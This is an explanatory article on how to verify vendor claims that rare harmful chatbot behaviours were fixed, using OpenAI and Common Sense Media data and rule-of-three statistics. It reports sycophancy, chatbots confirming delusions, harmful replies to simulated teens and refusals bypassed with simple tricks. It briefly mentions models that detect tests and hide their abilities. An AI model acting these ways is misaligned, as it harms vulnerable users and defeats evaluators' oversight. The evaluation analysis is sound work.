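# Verifying vendor claims that a rare harmful behavior has been fixed

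## How a rare failure is found, repaired and declared fixed

A repair claim is a public statement by a vendor, the company that makes or sells an AI system, that a harmful behavior of the system has gone away or become rarer. The behavior might be encouraging a delusion or giving dangerous medical advice. The rarer the behavior was before the repair, the harder the claim is to check. If it appeared once in a thousand conversations, a tester who ran dozens would probably see nothing wrong whether or not the repair had worked.

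### Chance in every answer

A chatbot's language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that sampling is why ChatGPT gives different answers when asked the same question several times. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one unlikely pick near the start can turn a refusal into a harmful reply.

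The temperature setting controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token, its answers to the same prompt can vary. Thinking Machines attributes this mostly to server load. It explains that the server processes many users' requests in batches, and that the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so rounding makes the sums differ slightly. Testers also can't always lower the temperature. According to Real Python, Anthropic's developer interface rejects any value other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

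Each input has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces the failure when it answers that input once. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that trying an input once can only give a measured rate of zero or 100%, and that shallow testing of this kind gave every model in the study a strong safety score. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single try misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three tries per prompt. Three tries help with prompts near the line between refusal and compliance, but they will almost always miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, because all three answers will be clean about 9,997 times out of 10,000.

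Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five small open models the same 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each, without using tricks to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but over 10,000 tries, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

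The "at least one in 10,000" measure is sensitive to any mistake by the grader, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the questions as failed through those errors alone. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader in this experiment erred less often than that, at least on that model's answers. The mechanism carries over to today's leading products, but the percentages do not, because the models tested are far weaker than the ones behind those products.

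A question's wording is another source of chance. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the questions in non-deceptive ways, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from below one in a million to about one in five after a plain rewording. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 conversations could therefore mean that every conversation carries a small risk, or that one conversation in a thousand contains wording that triggers the failure almost every time. Someone checking a repair by repeating one question many times would detect the first pattern but could miss the second entirely.

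### The product around the model

The model is one part of the product people use. The vendor places hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. Filters, usually smaller models trained to classify text, screen the model's inputs or outputs. Many products also have a memory that carries notes from earlier conversations into new ones.

Some products contain several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in August 2025, describes a fast model, a slower one for harder problems, and a router that chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, among other signals. OpenAI keeps training the router on real use, and smaller versions of the models take over once a user reaches a usage limit. Two people who send the same prompt at the same time may therefore get answers from different models.

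A published test result may describe only one of these layers. OpenAI ran the main safety evaluations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the model without the product's system-level safeguards, to see how the model itself behaves. The company warns that the error rates, which come from deliberately difficult cases, do not represent average traffic.

A product can also get worse while the model stays the same. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about its programming tool to three changes outside the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. A new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies, and broader tests later showed that it reduced performance by 3%. Developers who used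 the model directly, without the tool, were not affected. These changes affected quality, not safety, but similar changes could introduce a harmful behavior or bring one back.

Anthropic's staff did not at first reproduce the problems users were reporting. Many staff members were running different builds from the public one (InfoQ, 2026).

### From first reports to a fix

OpenAI went through the whole cycle in under a week in April 2025, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on Friday, April 25. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the release, OpenAI's tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off,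 but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update.

By Sunday, users' reactions had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, published a comparison of the two versions, showing that the old one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference. An OpenAI employee announced that the company had "found an antidote". On Monday the company began withdrawing the whole update anyway, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised further work on training, system prompts and guardrails in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

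Users caught this failure within two days because it was common. Rare failures give a much weaker signal. Anthropic found early complaints about its programming tool hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, even though those faults affected a good deal of traffic. Feedback can even be misleading, as it was in OpenAI's small trial.

Vendors have five usual repairs, and each leaves a checker with a different problem.

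- **Retraining** changes the model itself. It can remove the behavior at its root, but it touches everything else the model does. OpenAI believes that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together tipped GPT-4o into sycophancy.
- **New instructions** take hours to write and release. They are just as easy to change again, and users usually cannot see them.
- **A filter** blocks harmful text that it recognizes. The model behind it is as likely to produce the text as before.
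- **Routing** hands risky conversations to a different model. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, described a system that does this message by message and only temporarily. By October, OpenAI (2025) was sending users who showed signs of acute distress to a different model from the one it had first chosen for them. The repair works only where the router notices the risk.
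- **Withdrawing a feature or an update** is the surest of the five if the failure arrived with it. It does nothing about failures that were there already.

### What a small rate amounts to

Angell and colleagues calculate that a model that receives one million queries a day and gives one harmful answer per million will produce, on average, one harmful answer a day. On about 37% of days, it would produce none. A large chatbot handles far more than a million queries a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts the thousands of examples in a typical evaluation with the billions of queries a deployed model may process daily.

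Measured rates are often well above one in a million. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to grade 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Anthropic's Claude.ai. They found severe potential to distort a user's grasp of reality, such as the chatbot confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms they studied, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Conversations with this potential also got a thumbs-up more often than average, so a vendor that waited for users to complain would have missed many of them.

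### Who can look, and at what

Only the vendor could have run that study, because it holds the records of real conversations, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the system prompts and the history of every change. It also has a commercial interest in the result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders are right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework".

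Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that the developers then addressed. Private auditors sometimes also get non-public information, under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can influence the timing and scope of these audits and what the auditors publish. An accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the model, the software around it or the way people use it changes.

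Most outside testers, whether researchers, journalists or regulators, have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access, the ability to inspect or modify the weights and internal activity, is rare outside the company unless the vendor publishes the weights. Users can also study their own records. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo, a user of Anthropic's programming tool, analyzed 6,852 of her session files and documented that the tool had shifted away from researching a problem before editing the code. The symptoms she reported matched much of what Anthropic later confirmed. A user with a hundred saved conversations would have too few to study a rare failure this way. Someone who does find one may have nowhere to report it. Shayne Longpre of MIT, whose team has proposed a system for reporting flaws and tracking what developers do about them, told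 Stanford HAI that the means of finding and fixing flaws lag far behind those in cybersecurity.

### The vocabulary of a test, and a running example

A trial is one test with one outcome, such as a conversation that a grader marks as a failure or not. Trials are independent when the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Separate, fresh conversations are nearly independent, but successive messages in one conversation are not, because the model's earlier replies are part of the input for the next one.

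The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use, counted in a stated unit such as messages, conversations or users per week. The rate observed in a test can differ from the true rate by chance. For example, if a tester sees 10 failures in 10,000 independent trials, the observed rate is 1 per 1,000, but the standard exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. The 95% confidence level means that, over a great many tests, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

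Confidence levels account only for random sampling error. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. They still think the true figure is probably higher, because someone who later regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

Often the only figure that matters is the upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at the stated confidence. If a chatbot gets through 20 test conversations without a failure, the 95% upper bound is roughly 14%, or one conversation in seven, because a chatbot with that failure rate would still pass all 20 about one time in 20.

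Suppose a vendor's chatbot answers questions on many subjects, including combining medicines. A conversation on that subject counts as a failure if the chatbot gives dangerous advice, as defined by a written criterion. Before the repair, the failure rate was 1 in 1,000 conversations. The vendor now says it is below 1 in 10,000. If users hold 100,000 such conversations a day, the vendor is claiming that failures fell from about 100 a day to fewer than 10. An outside tester who holds 100 of these conversations with the repaired chatbot will probably see no failure, but the same test would have had a 90% chance of finding none before the repair.

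## What a claim of repair asserts

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had "mitigated" mental health problems among ChatGPT users and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, objected in a New York Times essay (also published in DT Next as *Moral hazard*). He wrote that Altman had offered little evidence and that the company should "prove it" if it believed it was ready.

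What would count as proof depends on what "mitigated" means. A vendor that calls a failure fixed could mean any of these:

1. The cases that users reported no longer reproduce.
2. The failure rate has fallen by some percentage.
3. The failure rate in ordinary use is below a stated limit.
4. No input can produce the failure.
5. The cause of the failure is gone.

### Five meanings of "fixed"

The claim about reported cases is the easiest to support. The vendor reruns each conversation that users reported many times, on the old version as well as the new one if it can. A single rerun proves very little, since an input with an elicitation probability of 5% would usually not produce the behavior even if the vendor had changed nothing.

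Reruns also leave out the cases that nobody reported. Suppose users of the medicines chatbot complained of dangerous advice about 30 combinations of drugs, and the vendor added a warning about each to the system prompt. All the reported cases now pass when rerun. But if those combinations accounted for only 2% of the failures, daily failures have fallen from about 100 to about 98.

To show a percentage fall, the vendor has to measure both versions with the same unit of use, mix of conversations, written criterion and grader. A change in any of these can produce an apparent fall by itself. A real fall can also be too small. An 80% reduction would leave the medicines chatbot with 20 failures a day, but its vendor promised fewer than 10.

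To show that the harmful behavior's rate is below a stated limit, the vendor needs a random sample of ordinary conversations, or something close to one, large enough to bring the upper bound on the rate below that limit. It doesn't need to know the old rate. A chatbot can meet such a limit and still be dangerous for some people. If it gives bad advice nearly every time someone calls a drug by its street name, and this comes up in five of roughly 100,000 conversations a day, the overall rate is only 1 in 20,000.

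Testing can refute but not confirm the claim that no input produces the failure, because there are always more inputs to try. The claim is hardly ever true of a language model by itself, because sampling can in principle produce any text unless the software discards the least likely tokens or blocks certain outputs. A vendor can make the claim true by giving up flexibility. For example, if ordinary program code lets through only answers from a list that pharmacists have approved, no input can produce dangerous advice. But the model itself is as dangerous as before, and the failures will return if the vendor drops the list or sells access to the model without it.

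To show that the cause is gone, the vendor has to say what it was and show by experiment that the failure disappears when engineers remove the suspected cause and returns when they put it back. This is feasible for a faulty line in a system prompt, but much harder when several training changes combined to produce the behavior, as OpenAI suspected of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Removing one cause also doesn't guarantee a low failure rate. Adler's essay describes ChatGPT as continuing to guide users into mental health spirals after OpenAI withdrew that update.

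### OpenAI's announcement of October 27, 2025

Thirteen days after Altman's statement, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gives figures for an update to ChatGPT's default model that had gone live on October 3. Its headline claim is that responses that fall short of OpenAI's desired behavior had become 65% to 80% less common. The details cover three kinds of conversation and four ways of measuring.

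| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory responses in production traffic (estimates) | GPT-5 of August 15 | 65% fewer | 65% fewer | about 80% fewer |
| Unsatisfactory responses to hard conversations, by clinicians' grading | GPT-4o | 39% fewer | 52% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Satisfactory responses on hard tests, by automated grading | GPT-5 of August 15 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
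| Reliability in long, hard conversations | no earlier score in the text | – | over 95% | – |

The headline range is for real conversations in production traffic. OpenAI first had to find the sensitive ones, and it warns that they are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. For suicide and self-harm, the 65% figure reflects other new safeguards as well as the new model, so it doesn't isolate the model's effect.

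The clinicians, who graded about 1,800 responses, compared the new model with GPT-4o. Every other comparison with a stated baseline uses the August 15 version of GPT-5. The choice of baseline matters if that version was worse than GPT-4o. For psychosis and mania, if the two measures were interchangeable, the new model's failure rate would be 61% of GPT-4o's and 35% of the August version's, so the August version would have failed about 1.7 times as often as GPT-4o. The measures are not interchangeable, so this only suggests that the August version was worse. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, had reported two weeks earlier that GPT-5 gave significantly more harmful responses than GPT-4o, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). If that is right, part of the 65% reduction reversed a decline that came with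 the release of GPT-5.

The jump from 27% to 92% is the most striking result and the easiest to misread. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, and that AI models graded the answers. Selecting those cases lowers the older model's score, since models of its generation had failed on them. It also means the error rates do not represent average production traffic, as OpenAI says in both documents. So neither the 73% of responses that fell short before the update nor the 8% that fell short after it is the share of distressed users who get a bad answer.

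OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance. A high score therefore shows that the model learned the guides, but not whether the guides are right. Clinicians judging whether a response was desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

The results are easier to compare as percentage reductions in unsatisfactory responses. For suicide and self-harm, the reduction was 65% in production traffic, 61% on the new automated test and 52% by the clinicians' grading. On two other self-harm tests in the addendum, it works out to 47% for intent and 44% for instructions. For psychosis and mania, the reduction ranged from 39% to about 90%. All of these figures describe the same update, and a vendor could truthfully advertise any of them.

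The figure for long conversations comes from scenarios in which users ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI chose these scenarios because they were likely to produce failures, so a score above 95% is a good result. The company doesn't specify whether this is a percentage of responses or of whole conversations, which makes a big difference when a conversation has a hundred responses.

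OpenAI's announcement reports how often these subjects come up, but not the base rate at which ChatGPT responds badly to them. About 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages contain some sign of suicidal thinking. For psychosis or mania, the shares are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. In a million messages, about 500 would contain signs of suicidal thinking. The announcement is compatible with ChatGPT having previously mishandled 10% of those, or 1%. A 65% reduction would take the failures from 50 to about 18 in the first case and from 5 to about 2 in the second.

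OpenAI claimed a percentage fall in failures and supported it with several kinds of evidence that agree at least on the direction. It did not claim that the failure rate in ordinary use was below any particular limit, or that failures had become impossible. It acknowledged that in rare cases the model may still not behave as intended.

### Adler's criticism and the May 2026 update

In an essay published the same week as these figures, Adler called them a small step and complained that OpenAI had left out the historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved. That is true of the figures on how common suicidal thinking and psychosis are among users, which cover a single period. The complaint is less fair to the reductions, which compare one version with another, though from an undisclosed starting point. He asked for regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly,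 like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety matters.

Within a month, the American nonprofit Common Sense Media (2025) published its own test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, run with a Stanford Medicine laboratory on accounts set up as teenagers'. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content but consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions. Harrison Dupré, in *Fundamentally Unsafe*, quotes the finding that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations. This suggests that OpenAI's 95% would not carry over to other kinds of long conversation, but it doesn't refute that figure, because the finding covers four products and a wider range of conditions.

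OpenAI's own later figures support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) covers cases where the danger becomes clear only gradually. A request that looks harmless by itself can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI had retrained the model to notice this and introduced "safety summaries", short notes about worrying content that carry over from one conversation to later ones for a limited time.

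OpenAI reports that "safe-response performance" in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The gains were 39% and 52%, respectively, in multi-conversation tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. The clinicians' October 2025 figures were also 39% and 52%, but they measured reductions in bad responses rather than gains in good ones, and the match is a coincidence.

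OpenAI gives neither the scores behind these percentages nor the number of test conversations. But a score can't exceed 100%, so one that rose by half must have started at 67% or lower. At least a third of the responses in the long suicide and self-harm test therefore fell short before the update, or at least half if OpenAI meant percentage points. Seven months earlier, the company had put reliability in long conversations above 95%. Both figures can be correct, because the October test used explicit requests for instructions and the May test used requests whose meaning depended on earlier messages. But a reader who took the 95% to cover long conversations in general would have been badly misled.

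The percentages also leave the size of the repair unclear. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60%, which removes a third of the failures, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three-quarters of them. The update is not the kind of report Adler asked for, because OpenAI ran these tests internally on conversations designed to be difficult and gives no new figures on how common such conversations are to compare with the October figures.

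### Outside tests in autumn 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, the settings, instructions and filters that it applies to accounts of users aged 13 to 17. It promised stronger protections, including alerts to parents. Common Sense Media's testing arm had just finished testing teenage accounts, so it reran the same prompts after the launch. It ran more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half before the launch and half after, and published the results in October as the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

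Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in response to 33% of those prompts before the launch and 23% after it. The share that received any resource, counting hotlines, named professionals and general medical services, went from 77% to 74%. Hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% on depression but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. ChatGPT pointed to a trusted adult in 94% of cases, up from 87%. It generally refused to supply methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food.

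This design is most relevant to claims of a percentage improvement, because the prompts stayed the same. The drop from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The drop in hotline mentions is harder to attribute to chance, but the institute concedes that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teen settings may not be responsible. The institute also didn't measure how closely its graders agreed.

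The failure rate is more informative than the change in it. Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a minimum of 95% for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis, and ChatGPT missed that minimum on three of five severe harms. A failure that occurs in 26% of test cases is not rare, and 201 prompts are enough to establish that. But specialists chose the prompts, so the 26% figure does not estimate how often real teenagers in trouble go without a referral.

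For the parental alerts, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI disputed this result most strongly. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports OpenAI's response that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active. OpenAI had told the Youth AI Safety Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and it later added this to its help pages. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and some for more. It stood by its conclusion but didn't publish how many there were of each, so the size of the valid test is unknown.

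The delay can't explain the results from two accounts that testers used for weeks. One account produced two alerts before the launch, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. The other produced two after the launch, both within an hour. Testers had sent 792 prompts from the two accounts that the psychiatrists considered serious enough for a crisis resource. Four alerts looks like very few, though a system designed to alert parents once per topic might send about as many.

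*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's other objections. The institute had spent seven days posing as 13-year-olds on accounts registered to adults, and ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI replied that its age prediction can take up to two weeks. It also said that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in crisis hotline resources displayed to users under 18. Both this and the institute's finding could be true. If more teenagers raised these subjects in September than in July, the number of hotline displays could rise while the share of conversations with one fell. The Associated Press reported that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

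In November the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a harsher result. Its researchers posed as children and judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses harmful, or 82% when they used simple tricks to get around refusals, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). One response was a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old. Parents almost never received alerts. Newsroom America doesn't give the number of responses or include a reply from OpenAI.

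Education Week (2025) reported that the same group had tested ChatGPT in August 2025 and counted 638 harmful responses out of 1,200, or 53%. A drop from 53% to 41% would be a modest improvement if the prompts and the definition of harm had stayed the same, but the published summary gives no reason to assume they did. Prompts written to probe for failures don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. They do show that failures remain possible, and the 82% shows that getting one takes little skill.

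Part of the disagreement is about which standard OpenAI should meet. The Center for Countering Digital Hate said that the stakes are too high for safeguards to "fail even once", which demands that no input produce the failure. Common Sense Media says it doesn't require perfection and asks for 95% on a defined set of prompts. OpenAI reported percentage improvements in 2025 and again in May 2026. ChatGPT could have improved as much as OpenAI reported and still fail both groups' standards. Neither group tested whether OpenAI had removed a cause of the failure, and they had little means of doing so without access to the model.

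### From "we found nothing" to "it is fixed"

Suppose that a test of the repaired medicines chatbot turns up no failures. To conclude that the failure rate in ordinary use is below the vendor's limit, one needs five premises:

1. The testers ran enough trials for a rate above the limit to show itself.
2. The grader catches failures when they occur.
3. The inputs resemble real use, long conversations included.
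4. The model behaves the same way in a test as it does with real users.
5. The system that the testers used is identical to the one that people use.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 59% sure that all of them are true. Even if they are, the argument supports only a conclusion about the rate of failures, not that failures are impossible or that their cause is gone.

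A test of 100 conversations is too small to verify the fix, since the old chatbot would usually have passed it too. Grading errors can mislead just as badly. If the grader misses nine out of ten dangerous answers, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 looks like 1 in 10,000, which is the improvement the vendor claims.

Outside testers have difficulty producing realistic inputs. A tester might ask about two medicines in one tidy question, while a real user mentions the first medicine early on and the second an hour later. OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 results for long conversations show how much this difference matters. Deliberately hard inputs also differ from real use, but this is usually safe because a chatbot that passes them will probably do better on easy ones. However, hard tests can still miss failures that their designers didn't think of.

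Adler's essay mentions models that already recognize when someone is testing them and hide what they can do. A chatbot could be more careful with an obvious test question than with a real one, and the testers would then be measuring how it behaves under test rather than in real use.

Most of OpenAI's objections to Common Sense Media concerned whether the systems were identical. Newly linked accounts could not yet send alerts, and a week was too short for age prediction. Alerts for eating disorders did not go live until September 10, more than two weeks into the second round of testing. Safety summaries raise a similar problem, because a new test account has no earlier conversations to summarize.

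Measurements on production traffic avoid much of this, because real users are using the actual product and there is no test for the model to recognize. They still depend on whether the vendor looked at enough conversations and whether its detectors and graders caught the failures. The 65% to 80% figure is therefore in some ways the strongest evidence that OpenAI published in October 2025, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since only OpenAI has the conversations.

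A claim that a failure persists needs much less evidence than a claim that it has been fixed. One correctly graded dangerous answer from the public product shows that the failure can still happen, however few conversations the tester held and however odd the question was. To dispute it, a vendor has to argue that the answer wasn't a failure or that the tester wasn't using the real product. OpenAI made the second argument about the parental alerts.

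## What a test with no failures proves

Suppose an outside tester holds 3,000 conversations with the repaired chatbot about combining medicines and finds no dangerous advice. The failure rate is probably low but may not be zero, and the tester can calculate how high it could still be.

### The rule of three

Let p be the failure rate per conversation. Each conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent conversations are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a completely clean test has a probability of exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

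upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is almost equal to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. The bound is therefore about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described it in the medical journal JAMA in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and stated it for samples of more than 30 patients (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). After 100 clean trials, the exact bound is 2.95% and the shortcut gives 3%.

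By the exact formula, a tester needs 2,995 conversations with no failures to rule out the medicines chatbot's old failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and 29,956 to show that the rate is below the 1 in 10,000 that the vendor claims. The smaller test can easily miss a partial repair. If the chatbot still failed once in 2,000 conversations, five times the promised limit, it would have a 22% chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a failure and almost no chance of completing 30,000.

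These numbers hold only if the grader never misses a failure. If it catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), and the larger test needs about 37,500 conversations. A grader that wrongly flags one clean conversation in 10,000 would also produce about three false alarms in a test of 30,000, so someone has to read whatever it flags.

Covering several kinds of failure at once also takes more conversations. Suppose the tester checks the same conversations for 20 kinds of dangerous advice, sees some of them, and wants one upper bound that holds for every kind that never appeared. The standard correction replaces 3/n with ln(20/0.05)/n, or about 6/n, so the tester needs about twice as many conversations to get the same bound. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) start from this correction in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential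 sampling design*, call it conservative, and derive tighter bounds.

### When a good chatbot fails the test

A chatbot that fails in exactly 1 in 10,000 conversations will pass the 30,000-conversation test only 5% of the time, as the tester intended. But chatbots that are better than promised can also often fail the test. One that fails once in 100,000 conversations, a tenth of the vendor's limit, passes about 74% of the time. One that fails once in 20,000, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time.

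A larger test can allow one or two failures. The upper bound is calculated as before, except that the tester now finds the failure rate at which one failure or fewer has a probability of 5%. This gives an upper bound of about 4.74/n after one failure, and the same method gives about 6.30/n after two. The table shows how allowing failures changes the chance of passing.

| Conversations | Failures allowed | Passes if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
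|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 47,400 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 63,000 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

The textbook formula for a confidence interval is no use when a test has no failures, because it gives an interval of zero width. Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997) wrote about this problem for emergency physicians in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, and Colombi and colleagues cite them as advocates of exact intervals.

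The tester has to choose a row of the table before starting. A tester who plans for 30,000 conversations, but extends the test to 47,400 after one failure and accepts the chatbot if there are no more, would pass a chatbot with a failure rate at the limit nearly 8% of the time. Allowing a second extension would raise that to about 9%.

Failing such a test doesn't show that the vendor's claim is false. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes a hypothetical customer-support chatbot that is acceptable only if it has serious failures in at most 2.5% of conversations. The measured rate is 1.8%, but the upper bound on the true rate is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support accepting the chatbot, though its true rate may well be acceptable.

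### How far a clean result should move belief

The 5% is the chance that a chatbot with a failure rate at the limit will pass. People usually want to know how likely it is that a chatbot that has passed is still at the limit, and that depends on how often repairs work. Suppose vendors announce 100 repairs, of which 80 leave the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 and 20 bring it down to 1 in 100,000. About 4 of the 80 and 15 of the 20 would get through 30,000 conversations without a failure. About one in five of the chatbots that passed would still have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

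Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change someone's mind. She compares two hypotheses, a given failure rate and half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the one she says safety reports most often claim. Dividing the probability of a clean test under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second gives the likelihood ratio:

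likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]^n

The odds someone should give the higher rate after the test are the odds they gave it before, multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same and the test provided no evidence about which rate is correct.

Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If the two possible failure rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a test with no failures is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 44%. A single failure would be 1.54 times as likely at the higher rate, which would take the probability to about 61%. Both results are weak evidence. If the higher rate is 1 in 100 and the lower is still half of it, a test with no failures takes the probability of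 the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the higher rate is 1 in 10,000, the probability only falls to 49%.

Kaur also finds that, above a rate of about 1.3 in 1,000, a clean result on 520 prompts carries more evidence than a single failure. This is true but easy to misread, because the failure doesn't always count against the fix. Above about 2.7 in 1,000, as she notes, a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate, since the higher rate would have produced more failures. At 1 in 100, where she says the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence, both results favor the lower rate.

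Kaur's most practical result is the rate below which this kind of testing stops working. She assumes that nobody can feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials, and asks that a clean result at least halve the odds of the higher rate. No clean result can do that if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A tester who could run a million trials would lower that boundary tenfold. Halving the odds is also a weak standard. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, Kaur's reasoning is that the regulator should want the odds to shift by a factor of 100. That takes 9,204 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

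The medicines vendor claims a tenfold reduction, which is easier to test than a halving. By Kaur's formula, 3,000 clean conversations multiply the odds of the promised rate over the old one by about 15, while 100 multiply them by 1.09.

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that may have a commercial interest in how people test AI systems. But anyone can check her arithmetic, which she describes as elementary, and she defends benchmarks against critics who call them nearly worthless. She also extends the calculation to testers who adapt their search for failures as they go, and for them a few well-designed attempts can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts.

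Readers could use the same arithmetic to assess vendors' published results if vendors gave the necessary figures. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

A clean result also isn't evidence about inputs unlike the ones in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, and the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. She points out that the benchmark prompts might still resemble what real attackers send, but we can't tell from her data whether they do.

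### Why 100 scenarios run 300 times are not 30,000 trials

Kaur's formula and the rule of three both assume that trials are roughly independent. A tester who struggles to think of realistic scenarios might write 100 and run each 300 times. If none of the 30,000 conversations shows the harmful behavior, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

That bound is correct if every scenario carries the same small risk, because repeating a scenario is as good as trying a new one. But if one scenario in 1,000 triggers the failure almost every time and the rest never do, the repeats add nothing. Even the unrepaired chatbot would have a 90% chance of passing, because the tester's 100 scenarios would probably not include a bad one. In that case the test amounts to 100 trials, and the upper bound is about 3%, or 1 in 34.

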